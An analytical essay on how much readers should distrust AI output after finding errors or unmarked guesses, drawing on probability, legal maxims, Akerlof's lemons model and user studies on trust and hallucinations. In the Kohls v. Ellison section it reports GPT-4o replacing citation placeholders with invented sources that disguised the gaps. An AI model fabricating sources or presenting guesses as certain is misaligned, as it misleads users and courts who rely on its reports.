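Marking a claim with a confidence level changes how much an error should count against the rest of the output. Both readers expected an unmarked claim to be false one time in five. Had the system marked the claim "25 percent", they would have expected it to be false three times in four, and neither would have had much reason to think worse of the other claims. The error could even make the marks more credible. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the marks are calibrated or that they mean nothing, with half of all claims true whatever the mark. A claim marked 25 percent has a 75 percent chance of being false if the marks are calibrated and a 50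 percent chance if they mean nothing, so finding that it is false raises the reader's belief that the marks are calibrated from 50 to 60 percent. If a claim marked 75 percent turned out to be false, that belief would instead fall from 50 to 33 percent.

The beta calculation assumes a single success rate for all claims. If a system is more accurate on some kinds of claim than others, as in the example of dates and job titles, a reader who can tell the kinds apart should keep a separate tally for each. Marking guesses would also help, but a reader who knows the subject can do part of the sorting without marks.

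### Conclusions that rest on every step

So far each false claim has cost the reader only that claim. In an argument, a calculation or a plan, later parts depend on earlier ones. If a conclusion requires twenty steps, each 95 percent likely to be right and independent of the others, all twenty hold with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A list of twenty separate facts, each 95% likely to be true, would be excellent, since 19 of them would be true on average. But if a proof has twenty steps with that same reliability, the chance that its conclusion has sound support is only slightly better than one in three.

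A guess lowers a conclusion's probability most when the argument is otherwise short and strong. If an argument has five steps, each 95 percent likely to hold, all five hold with probability 77 percent, which is enough for a reader who needs two thirds. If one of the five is an unmarked guess at 25 percent, the probability falls to 20 percent. If the system marks that step, the reader can check it, and if it turns out to be true, the probability rises to 81 percent. Without the mark, a reader who suspects a weak step somewhere may have to check all five or give up the conclusion. The reader can then reject the whole argument because its conclusion is too improbable, without judging whether the system is trustworthy in general.

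Claims that look separate can all depend on one guess. Suppose a system makes ten claims about a company's finances, all taken from one year's accounts, and each is 95 percent likely to be true if the year is right. If the system guessed the year with a 25 percent chance of being right, and the wrong year makes every claim false, the expected number of true claims falls from 9.5 to about 2.4. The text may not mention the guess, so the reader may have no sentence to doubt.

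Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make an argument look worse than it is. A conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. When two independent arguments of twenty steps support the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound is 59 percent, compared with 36 percent for a single argument. And if errors tend to occur together, perhaps because the system understands a problem fully or not at all, the chance that all twenty steps hold is higher than the product suggests. Multiplying is appropriate only when the conclusion needs every step and the steps would fail for separate reasons.

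### Trusting a witness after a false statement

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reasons for giving up a belief, which he called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence doesn't support it. If someone believes a wall is red because it looks red, a reliable friend's remark that it is white rebuts the belief. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall undercuts the belief, because a white wall would also look red under the lamp.

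An unmarked guess is an undercutting defeater for the claims around it, meaning that it removes a reason to believe them without giving a reason to think they are false. Once a reader finds that a system wrote a guess in the same assured tone as everything else, that tone is no longer a reason to believe the other claims. If background knowledge made a claim 30 percent likely and the system's assurance raised that to 90, losing the assurance takes the reader back towards 30 percent, not towards zero. This justifies rejecting the output in the sense of leaving its claims unused, but not concluding that they are false.

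The more common the guesses are, the less a reader should believe each confident statement. If four out of five confident statements are true, a confident tone is still some evidence of truth, and a reader who knows that figure should use it. Unmarked guesses don't weaken support from elsewhere, such as a linked document that the reader can open, because that support doesn't depend on the system's tone.

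Courts have a maxim for human witnesses in the same situation, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". English courts of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries treated it as a binding presumption against a witness who had lied. Most courts that still use it now treat it as an inference jurors may draw but don't have to. New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (1998), a model instruction, lets jurors who think a witness deliberately lied about a significant fact reject all of that witness's testimony or believe some of it. A note tells judges not to use the words "false in one, false in all". Just Security's *Proposed jury instruction for credibility of witnesses* (2024), from a New York criminal trial, gives jurors the same choice.

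The maxim has limits that bear on AI outputs:

- The falsehood must be deliberate. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1871 that the discredit of a witness depends on motive, and that jurors should be charitable about mistakes.
- It must concern something that matters to the case.
- It doesn't dispose of facts with other support. The Illinois court let jurors reject a liar's testimony only where nothing corroborated it. According to the US Department of Justice, one federal appeals court also excludes claims that rest on provable facts, such as having two children.

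Slater, an American judge, explained the requirement of a deliberate lie by quoting the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore: a person may err in memory, observation or skill on one point and still be competent on others. A willingness to lie, however, can affect everything the witness says. Distrusting the rest of the testimony is reasonable when the cause of the falsehood extends beyond the one statement. The requirement seems to rule out most errors by language models, since a wrong answer need not involve any intent to deceive, but the reason behind it can apply without that intent.

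When an AI system misreads a digit in a table, the error is like an honest slip and gives little reason to doubt the next paragraph. An invented source gives more reason for doubt, because whatever led the system to fill one gap with plausible text, without saying so, could have led it to fill any other gap the same way. The reader then has about as much reason to doubt the rest of the output as to doubt the rest of a lying witness's testimony, although nobody has lied. This doubt applies only to claims that rest on the system's word.

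The maxim also fails when the evidence comes from many separate sources. The blog post *A crank’s favorite gambit* (Respectful Insolence, 2006) describes how Holocaust deniers look for one faulty eyewitness account and use it to dismiss the whole historical record. Other witnesses and documents don't become less reliable because one person was wrong. If an AI system summarizes fifty studies and misreports one, that is a reason to distrust its reports of the other 49, since the same system wrote them all, but it is no reason to distrust the studies themselves.

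### The market for unmarked goods

A reader may have grounds for suspicion before finding any error, if those who supply the output gain little by making it better. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how much harm this can do in a market where only sellers can tell good products from bad. His main example is the market for used cars, where bad cars are called "lemons". Since buyers can't tell the cars apart, all sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars. Owners of good cars stop selling them, the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and buyers offer less.

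In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars with quality below 1. The average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they won't pay 1. At a price of 0.75, the average drops to 0.375, worth about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, and no car is sold. If buyers could see the quality, trade would add half a unit of value per car on average.

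This supports a buyer's decision to refuse everything, including goods that would have been worth buying. Akerlof counts the honest trade that disappears as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose. For the ten claims, the matching loss is the 1.25 that a reader with L = 2 could have gained from the five stronger ones. Akerlof also gives a closer parallel to unmarked guesses: in Indian bazaars, sellers mixed in stones that matched the rice in colour and shape, and housewives had to pick them out by hand.

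The model applies less directly to a single chatbot reply. Good claims stay in an answer even when readers distrust it, so the average quality doesn't keep falling as it does with cars. Distrust acts more slowly, by weakening developers' incentive to take care. If users judge by the average and can't see which claims a developer took care over, the developer loses most of the reward for that care, and a reader has some reason to expect less of it than users would be willing to pay for.

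Akerlof lists remedies that weaken this reason. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let customers punish bad quality by buying elsewhere, and licences certify skill. A well-known chatbot with regular users has a brand to protect, so this reason applies more strongly to text whose origin the reader can't trace. But a brand protects users only to the extent that they discover errors, because a false claim that nobody checks doesn't damage the brand.

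Lecture notes from MIT pair Akerlof's result with a rough inverse, the full disclosure principle. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, those with the best goods will do so. Buyers then assume the remaining goods are worse, which gives the next best sellers a reason to disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. Similarly, if some AI systems give evidence for their claims that readers can check, readers can reasonably count its absence against the others. Stating "95 percent" without such evidence doesn't have this effect, because a bad system can print it as easily as a good one.

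### When rejecting everything is a mistake

All of these arguments are weaker when errors do little harm. A reader with L below one third gains even from claims that have a 25 percent chance of being true, so the worst case does not justify rejecting the output. Someone collecting ideas to look into later is often in this position. The claims must also be separate, because an idea that rests on four others is not much use when one of them is false.

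Easy checks have a similar effect. A perfect check that lowers the payoff by less than 0.25 is worth making even on a claim with a 25 percent chance of being true, so a reader who follows the worst-case rule should still check each claim before rejecting any.

When checking every claim is impractical, the reader can check a random sample to learn how much of the output is guesswork. Ellsberg found that seeing two or four balls drawn from the unknown urn, half of them red, made people only slightly less reluctant to bet on it. A sample in which every claim is true can help more. If 47 percent of an output's claims were true, four random ones would all be true only about 5 percent of the time. A reader who finds all four true, and is willing to ignore possibilities that remote, can raise the low end of the range from 25 to 47 percent. For the reader with L = 0.8, this makes the worst case positive,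 at about 0.05 per claim.

Sampling helps most with long outputs. Suppose a system writes 100 independent claims, and the reader thinks it equally likely that 75 percent or 25 percent of such claims are true. With L = 2 and each check subtracting 0.6, using all the claims unchecked loses 50 on average, checking all of them loses 10, and rejecting them all gives 0. If the reader instead checks ten at random and uses the other 90 only when at least six of the ten are true, the reader gains about 8 on average. A system whose claims are true 75 percent of the time passes this test 92 percent of the time, while one whose claims are true 25 percent of the time passes it 2 percent of the time.

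The sample of claims a reader checks has to be random. A reader who checks the claims that look odd will overestimate the error rate, and one who checks whatever is easiest to look up will probably underestimate it. Even a random sample gives only an average error rate for the whole output, and doesn't show which of the unchecked claims are guesses.

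## What people do after finding errors

A reader who checks a random sample of claims can estimate the error rate of the whole output. But most people find errors by chance or when an answer doesn't work. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice errors and how far they then extend their distrust.

### A betting game with confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, asked online participants to judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw each question with the system's answer and confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then learned whether they were correct and won or lost money. The questions had invented premises because people had looked up the answers when the researchers tried real trivia. This left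 the confidence score as the main clue. The researchers measured trust by the size of the bet.

In normal operation, the system was right 70 percent of the time. It gave right answers a confidence of 45 to 85 percent and wrong ones 20 to 55 percent, so participants were used to wrong answers having low confidence. The researchers call this calibrated, although every answer above 55 percent was right and every answer below 45 percent was wrong. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. Someone who accepted every answer marked 45 percent or higher and rejected the rest would have judged about 91 percent of all answers correctly.

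A control group saw 60 normal items. A second group saw 10 normal items, then five wrong answers with 70 to 100 percent confidence, then 45 more normal items. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78 percent of answers correctly, compared with 89 percent. When the researchers compared each person's bets before and after the confident errors, they estimated that bets fell by 1.4 cents.

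For a third group, the five unusual items were correct answers given with only 10 to 40 percent confidence. These reduced bets much less than the confident errors did, but they reduced earnings nearly as much. After the unusual items, this group earned 4.2 cents per item, compared with 4.0 for the group that had seen confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

Some loss of trust was reasonable at first. In the first ten items, a participant would have seen two or three answers with a confidence of 70 percent or more, all right, and then five in a row that were wrong. But the 45 normal items that followed included about 12 more answers with that much confidence, all right, and bets still did not recover. Small bets were also a poor response to doubt in this game. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone more than 50 percent sure of a judgement would earn the most on average by betting the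 full 10 cents.

### One error or several

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bet | Average bet after item 40 | Judged correctly, up to item 40 | Judged correctly, after item 40 | Earned per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
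| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. The estimated drop was half a cent, so a small effect is possible, but the result counts against the idea that one error destroys trust. Bets fell furthest after five errors, and seven or nine errors did not lower them further.

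After nine errors, participants in the betting game judged 72 percent of answers correctly up to item 40 and 84 percent after it, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. This suggests that people can relearn which answers to believe and still hesitate to act on them. In the experiment with coloured dots, people also learned to interpret a biased score within 50 trials.

This is another reason to be cautious about exaggerating confidence to get people to follow good advice, since with exaggerated scores the system states more of its errors with high confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the study in which exaggeration helped did not examine its effects over time.

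### From one kind of question to another

To test whether distrust spreads, the researchers mixed trivia and mathematics questions, labelled each by type, and put the confident errors in only one type. Bets then fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so a little over half of the lost trust carried over to questions on which the system was working normally.

Some carry-over is reasonable, because both kinds of answer came from one system and a fault in one could affect the other. But participants learned the result of every bet, so they could discover that the other type was as reliable as before. They distinguished between the two types, but not completely.

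The game shows how distrust spreads to a system's later answers, which is not quite the same as rejecting the rest of a document. Participants also learned after every answer whether it was right, so they could not miss an error. Sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

### What users say about their trust

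People report very different reactions to errors in everyday use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (plausible but false outputs). Of the 187 who used language models, 49 percent said their trust had not changed, 20 percent reported a minor loss and 31 percent a significant one.

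Only 68 percent of participants said they had come across a hallucination themselves, so the 49 percent who did not report losing trust probably include people who had never noticed one. If only people who had noticed a hallucination lost trust, then 75 percent of them did. If everyone who had not noticed one also lost trust, the share falls to 28 percent. The true share seems closer to 75 percent, since people who have never noticed an error have less reason to become suspicious. But some participants apparently lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

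Few participants described anything close to distrusting all of a model's outputs. Two reported using language models less as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to searching with Google. Others trusted the models more for some uses than for others. One trusted the information completely if a mistake would be harmless, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. This person seems to be describing a higher threshold for acting on answers to important questions.

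The survey relied on self-reports, and some respondents contradicted themselves, for example by claiming to check everything but also accepting the model's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

### A court that rejected a whole declaration

In the Minnesota case *Kohls v. Ellison*, a reader rejected an entire document. Minnesota restricts spreading deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, to harm a candidate or influence an election. Two people challenged the law, and the state's attorney general defended it with written declarations from two experts. One of them, Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

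The law firm Dechert (2024) describes how this happened. Hancock wrote bullet points, put the word "cite" where he meant to add references, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the points into paragraphs. The model replaced these reminders, which marked where references were missing, with invented sources that made the gaps look filled. He missed the invented sources when he reviewed the text.

In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* excluded Hancock's whole declaration. The judge accepted that he was a qualified expert and had made an honest mistake, but she excluded the declaration "even if the propositions are substantively accurate" and did not consider a corrected version.

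Part of her reasoning was that Hancock had not checked the declaration's references with the software he normally uses for his academic articles. That omission affected every reference, so there was reason to doubt more than the three known to be wrong.

The judge had other reasons to exclude the declaration, which would have applied even if everything else in it was true. Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury, and the judge wanted courts to be able to trust such documents. She noted that fake citations waste courts' and opponents' time and money, and that lawyers who submit them face steep consequences. The exclusion was therefore partly a penalty, which makes it weaker evidence of how people revise their beliefs after an error. It also went further than the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything", which applies to deliberate lies.

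The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota admitted a declaration on much the same subject from the attorney general's other expert, Jevin West, and the distrust did not extend to him. The court had first rejected separate objections that his declaration was too general and contradicted his earlier book.

In a later case, a federal court in Washington State tied exclusion more directly to reliability. It held that invented citations made an expert's opinions inherently unreliable, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). Other outcomes are possible, and Dyer, Karim and Park observe in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) that the penalty tends to grow with the size of the oversight.

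Hancock missed the invented articles in his own declaration. The opposing side had every reason to look for mistakes, and it challenged them. Few chatbot users have an opponent checking their answers.

### Errors that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice flawed reasoning and what happens to their trust when they don't. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short scenario, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the system's step-by-step reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

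| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the error trusted the system about as much as participants who saw sound reasoning did (3.12 versus 3.23, a difference that was not statistically significant).

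The comparison doesn't prove that noticing an error caused the loss of trust. People who were already suspicious of AI may have been more likely to report errors, and having just reported an error may have led people to give a lower rating. But the differences between types of error are consistent with a causal effect. If trust depended only on whether someone reported an error, the reporting rates would predict average ratings of 2.67 for missing steps, 2.34 for contradictions and 2.37 for invented details. The actual ratings were fairly close.

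Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. People reported errors in 40.5 percent of cases when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt" and in 50.4 percent when it was hedged, though their trust hardly differed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so fewer false alarms may explain part of the gap. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

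Their participants had to answer a direct question about errors, which probably made them more alert than someone using a chatbot to get something done. In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 359 people could consult a chatbot while answering questions. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports that those who consulted it followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. They resisted wrong answers somewhat better than chance would explain.

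*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, in one case that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

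Some participants also saw a warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which showed them whether the answer was wrong.

### Who checks, and what they check

Being able to check answers helps only if people check the ones that need it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

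Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer. Some checked everything because they mistakenly believed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. As a result, trusting users leave wrong answers unchecked, and suspicious users spend effort confirming right ones.

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. People who checked answers with another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search did not. Yazan and colleagues did not assign people to these sources, so the result may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

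### How distrust and overtrust coexist

People who trust a system less after seeing its errors can still trust it too much, because they react only to the errors they notice. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user notices only four of the errors. The chatbot seems to the user to be right 96 percent of the time, but the real figure is 80 percent. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on the answers is worthwhile only if more than 90 percent of them are right. This user would therefore act on them even after counting every error they noticed, and the average result per answer would be a harm as large as the benefit of one right answer.

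In the study of flawed reasoning, about two thirds of participants reported the contradictions and invented details when asked, but most did not notice the missing steps. People probably notice errors less often in ordinary use, as the chatbot experiments suggest, but the rate must depend heavily on the subject and on what the user already knows.

People also suspect correct answers. If the user in the example reported errors at the rates Park and colleagues' participants did for invented details, they would flag about 13 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 correct ones. Almost half of the flagged answers would be correct, and about 9 percent of the rest would still be wrong. If the flaws were missing steps, the user would flag eight wrong answers and 12 correct ones, and 15 percent of the rest would be wrong, only slightly below the original 20 percent.

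A system with a few glaring errors could therefore lose more trust than one with many subtle errors. A developer who removes only the glaring errors may then raise users' trust by more than the gain in accuracy justifies.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often fail to separate. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured suspicion directly. If someone accepts a wrong answer, a study that measures only reliance cannot show whether they suspected nothing, suspected an error but didn't check, or checked and missed it.

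General warnings had weak and mixed effects in the reviewed studies. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people trust AI less as a source of information, but the false claims AI produced still influenced them as much as before.

More specific help seems to work better. In one experiment, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors on three kinds of task. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a visible inconsistency or the answer came with sources. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for targeted descriptions is still limited and that few studies examine organisations' own chatbots in real use.
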